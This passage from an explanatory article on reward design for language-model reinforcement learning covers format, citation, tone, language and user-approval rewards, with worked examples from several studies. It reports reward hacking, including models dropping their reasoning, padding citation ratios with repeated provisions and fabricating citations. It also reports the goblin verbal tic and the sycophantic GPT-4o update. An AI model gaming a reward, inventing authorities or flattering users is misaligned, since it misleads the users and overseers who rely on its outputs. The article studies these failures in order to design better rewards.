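| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra maths training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

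These averages are noisy, because one of the three benchmarks has only 30 problems and a single extra correct answer there adds 1.1 points to the average. Even so, the format reward helped the Llama and Mathstral models much less. All six models had extensive training in maths, so the results don't show whether a format reward would help a model with little mathematical ability. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains for such a model.

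The last difference is what the format requires. A maths model usually writes a valid boxed expression at the end of a worked solution, whereas answer tags take only a few tokens and can contain a guess. If the general model had stopped showing its working and just tagged a guess, its accuracy would have collapsed in much this way, but the published scores don't establish that the model did this.

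An accuracy reward was enough to prevent the collapse. In another run, the general model received a reward of 0.7 for giving the right number anywhere in the text and 0.3 for using the tags. The share of outputs with proper tags rose from 39.0 to 83.8 per cent, and accuracy rose from 25.8 to 32.5 per cent.

A designer can check for this risk before training by sampling a few hundred outputs and comparing the accuracy and length of the well-formed and malformed ones, using an answer extractor that works on both. If the well-formed outputs are less accurate or much shorter, a format reward is likely to make the model worse.

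### When a model can skip the reasoning

A model trained with an accuracy reward can still drop its reasoning if the format reward permits it. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on maths, code and logic. Their format reward accepted either alternating blocks of reasoning and answer or an answer block alone. Either format earned 3, and anything else earned −4. A correct answer earned another 3, and a wrong or unreadable one earned −5.

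By the end of every run, the models that could choose whether to write a reasoning block wrote only the answer block. They were less accurate than models that had to write a reasoning block first in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task. The average loss across all 24 was 3.6 points, and the largest was 8.2.

The reward values suggest how this could happen. If an output has the right format with probability q and the right answer with probability p, its expected reward is (7q − 4) + (8p − 5). Suppose a model gets the tags right 80 per cent of the time when it reasons first and 95 per cent of the time when it only answers. Reasoning first then lowers the expected format reward by 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, so it increases the total reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 1.05 ÷ 8, or about 13 percentage points. This loss shrinks as the model learns the tags, but by then the model may rarely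 produce a reasoning block, and GRPO can compare only the rollouts it samples.

A model that dropped the reasoning tags could still reason inside the answer tags, because the rule accepted any text there, including a worked solution. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems fell from 92.4 per cent with compulsory reasoning to 85.5 per cent, which would still be surprisingly high for a model that wrote no working at all. The model probably moved some of its working into the answer block, although outputs did become much shorter in the run whose length Sanyal and colleagues plotted.

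Their experiment with larger rewards for fuller formats doesn't support the abstract's further claim that the collapse persists when the fuller format earns up to four times as much. It rewarded three nested formats: a boxed answer earned 1, a boxed answer inside answer tags earned 2, and a reasoning block followed by such an answer earned 4. An output lost 4 for each format it failed to satisfy. The rewards were added together, so the full format earned 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and a box alone earned 1 − 4 − 4 = −7. The models learned the box first but went on to learn the two fuller formats, whose scores rose together after 150 to 200 steps.

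In a separate test, an output could satisfy only one of the three formats, and all three earned the same reward. Every run converged on the box format. This is better evidence that training favours the easiest format, but with equal rewards, it doesn't show that training would favour an easier format over one with a larger reward. The box format also allowed any amount of free text before the box, so outputs could use it and still include the reasoning.

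The weight of the KL penalty affects how readily a model changes format. At a weight of 0.1, the policy moved to short answers and a higher reward, while at 0.3 it stayed closer to the starting model, wrote longer outputs and received a lower reward. A stronger penalty can therefore preserve reasoning, but it also restricts other changes, including useful ones. Accepting only one format, with the reasoning before the answer, is a more direct solution.

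### A format reward that may protect reasoning

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing such a requirement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two responses. They defined the bias rate as the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when they added an irrelevant feature, such as extra length or a citation in the worse response. The training reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 if the format was wrong.

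| Measure | With format reward | Without format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rate (lower is better) | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| RewardBench | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| JudgeBench | 49.7% | 42.9% |
| RMB | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| RM-Bench | 59.3% | 60.9% |

The last four rows show agreement with the reference verdicts on general tests of judging. Removing the format reward raised the bias rate, while agreement fell on two of these tests and rose on the other two. Each bias rate is based on about 3,200 verdicts, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the difference between the rates. That difference could still change if the training were repeated with a different random seed.

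Zhou and colleagues think that without the format reward, the model skipped its reasoning and went more directly to a verdict. Another of their comparisons is consistent with this. They normally fine-tuned the model on examples with written reasoning before reinforcement learning. When they used examples with only verdicts but kept the format reward, the final bias rate was 14.3 per cent, about as high as when they removed the format reward. When they skipped fine-tuning altogether, the rate was 12.7 per cent.

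### Choosing the details

A binary reward suits a simple tag rule that the model already satisfies fairly often. Partial credit is more useful for a schema with many fields, where complete answers may be rare at first. Rewarding each correctly typed field, and giving nothing for an empty object, would still provide a signal early in training without creating the safe option in Hu and colleagues' rule.

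In GRPO, a format bonus has the same effect as a format penalty of the same size. Zhou and colleagues subtract 0.5 for a bad format. Adding 0.5 for a good format instead would raise every reward in the group by 0.5 and leave the advantages unchanged.

The required format should put the answer where the model already tends to put it. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models to write code. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely produced proper reasoning tags or used answer tags, but it reliably put its code in standard code blocks. It was the only one of the three to improve consistently on all three coding benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter model followed the requested format more closely, but its success rate on one benchmark fell from 8.8 to about 6.5 per cent. A checker that accepted only answer tags would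 have marked most of the smallest model's correct programs as failures.

This raises the question of whether a malformed but correct answer should earn credit. Take a group of four rollouts, with one correct and well formed, one correct but malformed, and two wrong but well formed. Using Zhou and colleagues' reward values, the advantages depend on how the checker reads the answer:

| Scoring rule | Correct, well formed | Correct, malformed | Wrong, well formed |
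|---|---|---|---|
| Answer must be in the tags, no format penalty | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Answer can be anywhere, 0.5 penalty for bad format | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Answer must be in the tags, 0.5 penalty for bad format | 1.61 | −1.15 | −0.23 |

The last rule penalises a formatting mistake twice, because a correct but malformed answer loses its accuracy reward and also receives the format penalty. Training therefore pushes against that answer five times as hard as against a wrong answer that is correctly formatted. A designer who wants a strict checker should usually leave out the separate penalty, unless the model produces the format too rarely to learn it from the accuracy reward.

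Giving a malformed answer no credit is reasonable when a program must use the output directly, as with a tool call or a database record, because the answer is useless to the program. When a lawyer will read the answer, a missing tag matters much less than a wrong conclusion, so the checker can accept the answer anywhere in the output while a small format reward maintains the structure. The checker still has to identify one final answer, because if it accepts any output that mentions the correct number, a model can earn the accuracy reward by listing several candidates.

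## Rewarding citations

A program can check tags and schemas completely, because everything it needs is in the output. A citation also refers to a statute or case outside the output, which may not exist or may be irrelevant to the question. A designer can reward citations by counting them, or by checking their form, whether the cited authorities exist, or whether those authorities support the conclusion. A model can earn any of these rewards with citations that are useless to a lawyer.

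### Counting citations

A reward that counts citations is the easiest kind to write and to game. Sahoo and Shenk's reward counted citations along with jargon and length, and it gave the same credit for citing a real case, an invented one, an irrelevant one or one already cited.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested which answers a superficial scorer would favour. The scorer used only the number of citations in an answer, how well they followed standard formats, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. Naboulsi gave it 3,600 pairs of answers, each with one from a base model (trained only to predict text) and one from the same model after further training as an assistant. It rated the assistant's answer higher in 86 per cent of pairs. The scorer was rewarding the number of citations, since 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers were ties.

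Naboulsi also found that asking nine assistant models for at least two citations raised the share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised it only to 45 per cent. This suggests that a policy under pressure to cite more will invent many citations. It doesn't establish that rewards cause fabrication, because Naboulsi changed the prompt and not the training, and most of the increase over the base models was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

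### Checking the form

Hu and colleagues include a citation-format reward among their auxiliary rewards. The reward is 1 if every statute citation in an output follows the standard form, and 0 if any is malformed or there are none. Extra citations add nothing to the reward but can introduce errors, so the policy can gain by citing less. If the model gets the form of each citation right 90 per cent of the time, an output with one citation earns 0.9 on average, while an output with five earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The safest output contains one citation that the model can reliably format.

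A correctly formatted legal citation is no evidence that the cited authority exists. The format follows general rules that a model can learn from any large set of legal documents, so the model can produce plausible names for cases that no court ever decided.

Sahoo and Shenk measured form with a Citation Plausibility Rate, the share of an output's citations that pass simple rules. A citation to a published volume passes if the series is on a list of 13, the volume number is between 1 and 600, the year is between 1789 and 2025, and the page number is at most 9,999. A bare case name passes if each party has at least three characters, so "Cat v. Dog" passes. The rules also reject genuine citations to volumes 601 through 999 of the second and third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes US appeals court decisions.

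They then audited the trained model's outputs on 84 questions. Their extractor found 12 case names, 8 of them distinct, and all 12 passed. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, closely resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real 1986 Supreme Court decision. The average plausibility rate was only 0.107, but outputs without citations score 0. Nine outputs with a perfect score and 75 without citations would give this average.

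The audit doesn't establish how many of the names were invented. The extractor keeps one capitalised word per party, so it turns *United States v. Scott* into *States v. Scott*. Sahoo and Shenk take the repetition of *Boxx v. Long* as a sign of a memorised pattern, but this name may also be a truncation, since a US appeals court decided *Boxx v. Long Warrior* in 2001. Telling real names from invented ones requires the full text and a case database.

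### Checking that the authority exists

Hu and colleagues' authenticity reward does use a database, though of statutes, not cases. It covers the citations in the model's reasoning trace, the text that precedes the answer, and works as follows:

1. Extract the statute's name, the article number and the quoted content from each citation, using text patterns or a language model.
2. Convert the quoted content and every statute in the database into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and find the real statute most similar to the quotation.
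3. Accept the citation if the quotation appears word for word in that statute, the article number is the same, and the name is the official one or an accepted alias.
4. Divide the number of accepted citations by the number of all citations. If there are no citations, the reward is 0.

A citation fails the word-for-word test if it paraphrases the right article or quotes it under the wrong number, so a failed citation isn't necessarily an invented law. The definition also doesn't specify how to treat a citation that gives a name and number but quotes nothing, even though the search depends on quoted text.

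A larger problem is that the reward is the share of citation mentions that are genuine, and repeated mentions count. A trace with two genuine citations and one false one scores 0.67. Deleting the false one would raise the score to 1, but the model would have to learn which one is false. Mentioning a genuine provision five more times raises the score to 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, and requires only one provision that the model reliably gets right, whether or not it is relevant.

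The measure comes from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which used it to evaluate answers and to help select training examples that the model still got wrong. The paper scored relevance separately and listed citing a genuine but irrelevant provision as its own type of error. The authenticity reward checks only that a provision is real, so a road safety rule cited in an answer about inheritance would still earn it.

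### The citation-ratio experiment

Hu and colleagues tested whether a policy would exploit this ratio, and their experiment produced the shared gain and the empty gain described earlier. Both reinforcement learning runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same data and primary rewards, with authenticity as the only auxiliary reward. The researchers tested the starting model and the two resulting models on the same subset of ChJGBench.

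| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Reward always on | Reward on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions per distinct relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Law | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

With the reward always on, citations per response and mentions per relevant statute both grew about fourfold, as they would if the policy repeated the same provisions. Repetition could not raise the Law score, because Hu and colleagues' definition for ChJGBench counts each combination of statute and article only once. The score also covers only the court's reasoning in the drafted judgment, so padding the earlier reasoning trace doesn't affect it directly.

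The primary score stalled but did not fall, so this empty gain is evidence of wasted optimisation and padded text, not of damage to legal accuracy. However, Hu and colleagues report only Law for these runs, so the padding could have affected other parts of the judgment, such as sentencing.

The scheduled run's higher Law score is weaker evidence. The difference of 0.012 comes from one reported result for each method, with no repeated training runs. The experiment also has no run with the primary rewards alone, so we can't tell whether a brief authenticity reward is better than none.

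### How much of the rise was dilution?

Hu and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to dilution of the false citations by repeated genuine ones. The averages allow a rough test. The fine-tuned model made 3.18 citations per response and 45.8 per cent of them failed the check, which is about 1.46 failures. If the always-on model had made the same number of failures among its 12.46 citations, its authenticity would have been

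1 − 1.46 ÷ 12.46 = 0.88

The actual authenticity was 0.934. On this calculation, dilution accounts for 0.34 of the 0.39 rise, or about 87 per cent. The rest must come from a drop in failures per response, from 1.46 to about 0.82 (6.6 per cent of 12.46 citations).

The split depends on which change is calculated first. If the drop in failures is calculated first, with genuine citations held at their original 1.72 per response, authenticity is 1.72 ÷ (1.72 + 0.82) = 0.68, which leaves about two-thirds of the rise to dilution. In either order, dilution explains most, but not all, of the rise.

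The scheduled model's figures work out to about 1.02 failures per response, so the always-on model may have made slightly fewer false citations, even though its responses were far more repetitive.

These estimates are rough because authenticity is the average of each response's ratio, not the ratio of the totals. If one response has ten citations, nine of them genuine, and another has two, both false, their average authenticity is 0.45, but 9 of the 12 citations, or 75 per cent, are genuine. Responses with no citations complicate the estimates further, because they score 0 without containing a false citation. If training made such responses rarer, authenticity would rise even without dilution or better citations. Counting the failures in each response would avoid both problems.

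### Checking support

Another of Hu and colleagues' auxiliary rewards uses a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to judge whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. The reward is 1 for direct support, 0.5 for potential support, and 0 if the statutes contradict the conclusion or are irrelevant to it.

This rule discourages irrelevant citations, but it doesn't check the conclusion itself. If the model wrongly concludes that the crime was theft, citing the theft article directly supports that conclusion and can earn a reward of 1. An invented provision with suitable wording might also earn 1, because the rule doesn't require a lookup. The controlled experiment covered only authenticity, so it doesn't show how a policy would exploit this reward in practice.

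The legal validity reward that Cai and colleagues use reduces the first problem because it depends on the standard legal answer. But it is a single grade for several qualities, so a higher reward doesn't show that the citations improved.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained to write research reports, divides the grading of citations into smaller judgments. A language model grades how fully the cited passages support each claim in the report. If a claim has no citation, the language model decides whether it needed one, so a policy can't avoid the check by leaving citations out. A separate reward measures the share of distinct citations that refer to a real source in the system's store, so repeating a citation doesn't raise the reward.

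### Designing a better reward

A reward that counts each authority once still allows padding with different irrelevant ones. Preventing this requires a list of the authorities that the answer needs. Precision is the share of cited authorities that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (distinct authorities cited + authorities on the list)

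One of Hu and colleagues' examples concerns a man who sold petrol without a licence. The reference judgment relies on Articles 225, 67, 72, 73 and 76 of China's Criminal Law. Their trained model cited the first four and also Article 52, on fines. The table compares this answer with four invented ones:

| Articles cited | Mentions | Authentic share of mentions | Authentic share of distinct articles | F1 |
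|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225, 67, 72, 73 and 52 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 225 only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 225, 67 and one that doesn't exist | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The same three, with 225 mentioned ten times | 12 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ten real articles on unrelated subjects | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only F1 ranks the trained model's answer first, but it penalizes correct citations that the reference judgment didn't include. Hu and colleagues consider Article 52 a correct addition, yet leaving it out would raise F1 from 0.80 to 0.89. A reference list could mark some authorities as acceptable but not required, and the score could then ignore them.

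The list can also allow partial credit. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026), a study of Ontario tenancy law, gives half credit in one of its scores for citing the right section without the right subsection. Partial credit helps early in training, when exact matches may be rare.

A citation reward needs to measure both precision and recall. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that writes critiques. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote too many critiques and its benchmark results worsened. A reward based on F1 worked for longer, but the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first. For citations, a program can remove duplicates before it calculates F1.

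Adding an F1 reward alongside the authenticity ratio would not solve the problem. Repeating a genuine provision leaves F1 unchanged and raises the ratio whenever the trace contains a false citation, so repetition still increases the total reward. The designer has to replace the ratio or calculate it over distinct authorities.

Existence checks are much more reliable for statutes than for cases. The Ontario study could treat any citation outside the 358 provisions in its collection as an error. Case databases have gaps, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. Naboulsi therefore recorded unmatched legal citations as unverifiable. On a mixed sample of 50 legal, medical and scientific citations, automated database searches agreed with hand labels only 46 per cent of the time. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96 per cent, but 88 per cent of the citations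 were real, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 88 per cent.

On a harder sample of 150 citations, with more fabrications, the checker's weighted accuracy was 72 per cent, against 55 per cent for accepting everything. The checker also became harsher partway through the study, marking 49 per cent of citations as fabricated, up from 37 per cent, although the mix of citations had barely changed. During training, a shift like this would change the reward even if the policy stayed the same. A designer can detect it by regularly running the checker on the same set of known citations.

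Sahoo and Shenk propose changing their citation reward to count only citations that appear in a case database. This would stop rewarding invented cases, but the policy could still raise its reward by repeating a real case unless the count covered only distinct ones. Even then, it could cite real cases that are irrelevant to the question.

### A staged reward for Thai law

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, combined several of these checks. Their prompt contains the question and up to ten sections of Thai law, and the model must cite the sections it relies on. The citation reward has three parts:

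- Correct XML format earns 1. Otherwise, the whole rollout scores 0.
- Citing only sections from the prompt earns a flat 0.5. Citing any other section reduces the whole rollout's score to 0.
- The F1 score against the reference sections adds up to 1.

Unlike the authenticity ratio, the flat 0.5 doesn't grow when the model repeats a genuine citation. The second check also needs no legal database during training, because a program can compare the citations with the prompt. But it makes the model dependent on the search system that supplies the sections. In testing, that system limited the best possible F1 to 0.92 on questions about financial law and 0.48 on tax rulings.

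Reducing the whole score to 0 when the model cites a section outside the prompt can discourage useful citations. Suppose that an answer needs two sections, the model has cited one, and a separate reward for answer quality pays 0.7. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.67 + 0.7 = 2.87, and correctly adding the second section would raise it to 3.2. Adding a citation therefore increases the expected reward only if the chance that it is from outside the prompt is below about 10 per cent. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), an earlier account of the reward, describes a milder penalty, in which the model loses the 0.5 and the F1 reward but keeps the format reward.

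The Thai experiments also test whether a good citation reward is enough by itself. The answer reward in these runs measured either similarity to a reference answer or a language model's grade for covering that answer without contradicting it. These are the results for one 7-billion-parameter model on the financial law questions:

| Training | Citation F1 | Coverage of the reference answer | Consistency with it |
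|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.823 |
| Citation rewards only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.804 |
| Citation rewards and similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.855 |
| Citation rewards and model grade | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.871 |

Citation rewards alone raised citation F1 by 56 per cent, while the answers became slightly worse. Adding either answer reward improved the answers and raised citation F1 further. Akarajaradwong and colleagues repeated only the testing, so the small declines might not recur in another training run, but the gains from adding an answer reward are much larger.

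On familiar questions, the model cited more of the right sections and fewer wrong ones, so the citation gain wasn't gaming, but the answers didn't improve. On the tax rulings, citation rewards alone didn't improve citations either. Citation F1 went from 0.185 to 0.166, a drop small enough to be sampling noise. With the similarity reward added, it rose to 0.248.

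## Rewarding tone, language and personality

Simple rules can't determine whether a judgment reads as neutral, although a program can look up a cited section. Designers who want a particular tone usually give another language model written scoring instructions, called a rubric, and use the model's score as the reward. The score depends on everything that influences the scoring model, including features not in the rubric.

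### Scoring tone with a rubric

Hu and colleagues include a tone reward among their six auxiliary rewards. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reads each response and gives it

- 1 if it is formal, neutral and objective
- 0.5 if it is generally so, with only minor subjective or emotional expressions
- 0 if it is informal or contains substantial subjective or emotional language.

The rubric does not assess legal correctness, so a formally worded judgment with the wrong outcome scores 1. It may also penalise necessary content. In a case about threats, the court has to quote them, and the scoring model might count the quoted words as emotional language. The policy could then raise its score by leaving out the quotation.

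Hu and colleagues give no separate result for the tone reward, so its effect is unknown. They compared Gemini with three annotators with legal training on 500 pairs of reasoning traces, and it matched their majority verdict 84 per cent of the time. But that comparison tested whether Gemini could choose the more helpful or more factually correct trace, which is a different skill from scoring tone.

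Even a scoring model that applies its rubric sensibly can favour features that nobody chose. Early in training for a formal tone, rollouts differ a lot in formality, and those differences dominate the scores. Once almost every rollout is formal, incidental features such as stock phrases account for more of the remaining variation in scores, and GRPO keeps training the policy on that variation.

Suppose that every rollout now scores 1 or 0.5. The scoring model gives 1 to 80 per cent of rollouts that open with a Latin maxim and to 70 per cent of those that don't, so their average scores are 0.9 and 0.85. If half the rollouts have a maxim, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.22. If no other reward varies within the group, the average advantage of rollouts with a maxim is therefore about 0.05 ÷ 0.22 = 0.23 higher than that of the rest. Halving the weight of the tone reward wouldn't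 help, because it would halve both the difference in averages and the standard deviation. Over thousands of rollouts, this small preference could make Latin maxims very common in the model's judgments.

### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented example of such a preference. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy, for which the model was instructed to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI used a reward for this style to train its models to adopt the personality. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

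The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since that model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but a larger one with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation.

That investigation found the habit concentrated in one place. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Relative to their number, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as all other responses:

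(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A general trend in internet writing would have raised the numbers more evenly. The concentration suggested that the personality was responsible, but it didn't show how much of the effect came from the training reward and how much from the instructions, which already asked for playful language.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs that its models had produced during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with either word.

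Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks make the word "goblin" more likely. Responses to a request for a fantasy story will use it more often than responses to a tax question, and may also earn higher style scores for unrelated reasons. A comparison across all tasks would mix the effect of the word on the score with the effect of the task.

The figure of 76.2 per cent is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the preference was. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word. A stricter test would replace the creature word in each output with an ordinary one and score both versions. A lower score after the replacement would show that the word itself was earning reward.

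### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 3 to 9 per cent with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.1 to about 0.3 per cent without it. Such transfer is unsurprising, because the same parameters produce both kinds of output and the reward did not penalise creature words elsewhere.

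The habit also spread through reused data, because OpenAI used some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on those examples learns the habit by imitation, and its outputs may then become new examples. OpenAI also found similar verbal tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

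OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

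The case shows how a habit could outlive the reward that produced it, although this timing means it doesn't prove that this one did. Switching off a reward doesn't change examples it has already shaped, so a designer who reuses rollouts as training data also has to search those examples for the habit.

OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy from the goblin verbal tic. Of the four outcomes described earlier, this is closest to an empty gain, since the policy could raise its style score with the tic instead of a better personality. The tic was also easy to notice, while a legal model's overuse of "notwithstanding" would be much harder to spot.

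### Rewarding the language of the reasoning

A program can compute a reward for using the right language by counting words, without a scoring model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company gave up a little performance for readability by adding the proportion of words in the target language directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, reasoning entirely in the wrong language loses as much reward as a wrong answer. Using foreign words for a tenth of the reasoning reduces the reward by 0.1, so it raises the expected total only if it improves the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

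Padding can raise this ratio, just as it can raise the share of genuine citations. Chinese reasoning with 20 English words out of 200 scores 0.9, and adding 200 words of Chinese padding would raise the score to 0.95. DeepSeek doesn't report this kind of padding.

To measure how much the language consistency reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable with it. Maths results were comparable with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek plots these results without stating how much worse the coding results were, and it didn't repeat the comparison on the full model.

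Later experiments found larger costs. *Beyond English-Centric Training*, by Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems in German or Chinese. The language reward had the same weight as the accuracy reward. Accuracy in the table is an average over six languages, and the middle column covers questions in the training language:

| Training | Responses in the training language | Accuracy |
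|---|---|---|
| German, accuracy reward only | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| German, with an instruction to use the language | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| German, with the instruction and the language reward | 99.9% | 52.0% |
| Chinese, accuracy reward only | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Chinese, with an instruction to use the language | 99.6% | 53.7% |

The German-trained model lost 9.4 points when the language reward made it use German. The Chinese-trained model also lost 7.6 points without a language reward, because the instruction was enough to make it use Chinese. This suggests the loss comes mainly from reasoning in a weaker language, not from exploiting the reward. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) supports this explanation, since prompting and fine-tuning on 100 to 250 examples also improved language matching but lowered accuracy.

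German training with the language reward still improved the model, but by about three-tenths less than German training without it. The model started at 30.9 per cent and gained 21.1 points with the reward, compared with 30.5 without it.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tracked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as it drifted from Ukrainian to English during training. The model was trained on school maths problems in Ukrainian and rewarded for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 53.8 to 70.9 per cent, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9 to 0.3 per cent. Some early rollouts happened to switch to English, and these were correct more often, so GRPO gave them positive advantages and made English more likely. Adding a language reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy.

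The drift depended on how hard the problems were. A smaller model trained on Korean school maths kept 94.0 per cent of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 per cent and accuracy rose from 43.1 to 47.5 per cent. A pilot run on easy questions may therefore not show whether the full run will need a language reward.

Another way to limit the drift was to sample rollouts less randomly, so that the Ukrainian run produced fewer English solutions. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 kept 81.2 per cent of the words in Ukrainian without an extra reward, but it reduced accuracy by 5.3 points, to 65.6 per cent.

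### Reducing the cost of consistency

Whether a language reward seems costly depends partly on the measure. If a Thai lawyer can't read English, a correct answer with English reasoning may be useless. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, therefore count a response only if it is both correct and entirely in the language of the question. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths, averaged over ten languages:

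| Training | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| GRPO with accuracy and format rewards | 3.3% |
| The same, with a language reward | 26.3% |
| LANG | 28.6% |

On this measure, ordinary GRPO lowered the model's score and the language reward raised it greatly. Before training, the model was correct 23.8 per cent of the time when answers in any language counted, so even the stricter score of 26.3 per cent is an improvement.

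LANG is meant to make correct reasoning in the right language more common during training. It adds a hint to each question, taken from the start of a worked solution in the same language. The hint is the full solution at first, shrinks to half of it midway through the schedule, and then shrinks to nothing. Hints end earlier for languages in which the model already succeeds often. The reward is 1 only if the language, format and answer are all right, so a wrong answer in the right language gets no reward. The gain over the simpler language reward is a modest 2.3 points, and the method needs worked solutions in every training language.

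The reward also has to be strong enough to change the language. Among the baselines in *Think Natively* (2025), training on accuracy alone gave the highest accuracy but a language consistency of zero. With a softer language reward, models still had trouble staying in the right language, especially the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A designer might instead let the model reason in any language and require only the answer to be in the reader's language. Instructions alone don't reliably achieve this. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two reasoning models this way in eight languages. On the hardest problems, one model answered in the requested language less than 90 per cent of the time for six of the languages, and the other for seven. The designer would still need to check the language of the answer, and anyone examining the reasoning would have to read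 it in whatever language the model used.

### User approval as a reward

Some personality rewards come from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed what they said, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

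OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the use of memory and fresher data. In what it described as an early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

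Adding a reward can weaken the primary reward's influence even if the primary reward itself doesn't change. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.8 from the primary reward and a flattering one earns 0.6. If a reward based on user feedback adds 0.4 to the frank answer and 0.7 to the flattering one, the totals are 1.2 and 1.3. The frank answer still scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward, but the flattering one now has the higher total, so training favours it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

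The model's sycophancy got through testing partly because no test measured it. Most offline evaluations looked good, and so did A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

The A/B tests also overlapped with the reward, because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on both the tests and the reward. A useful test of a style reward has to measure something that the reward doesn't.

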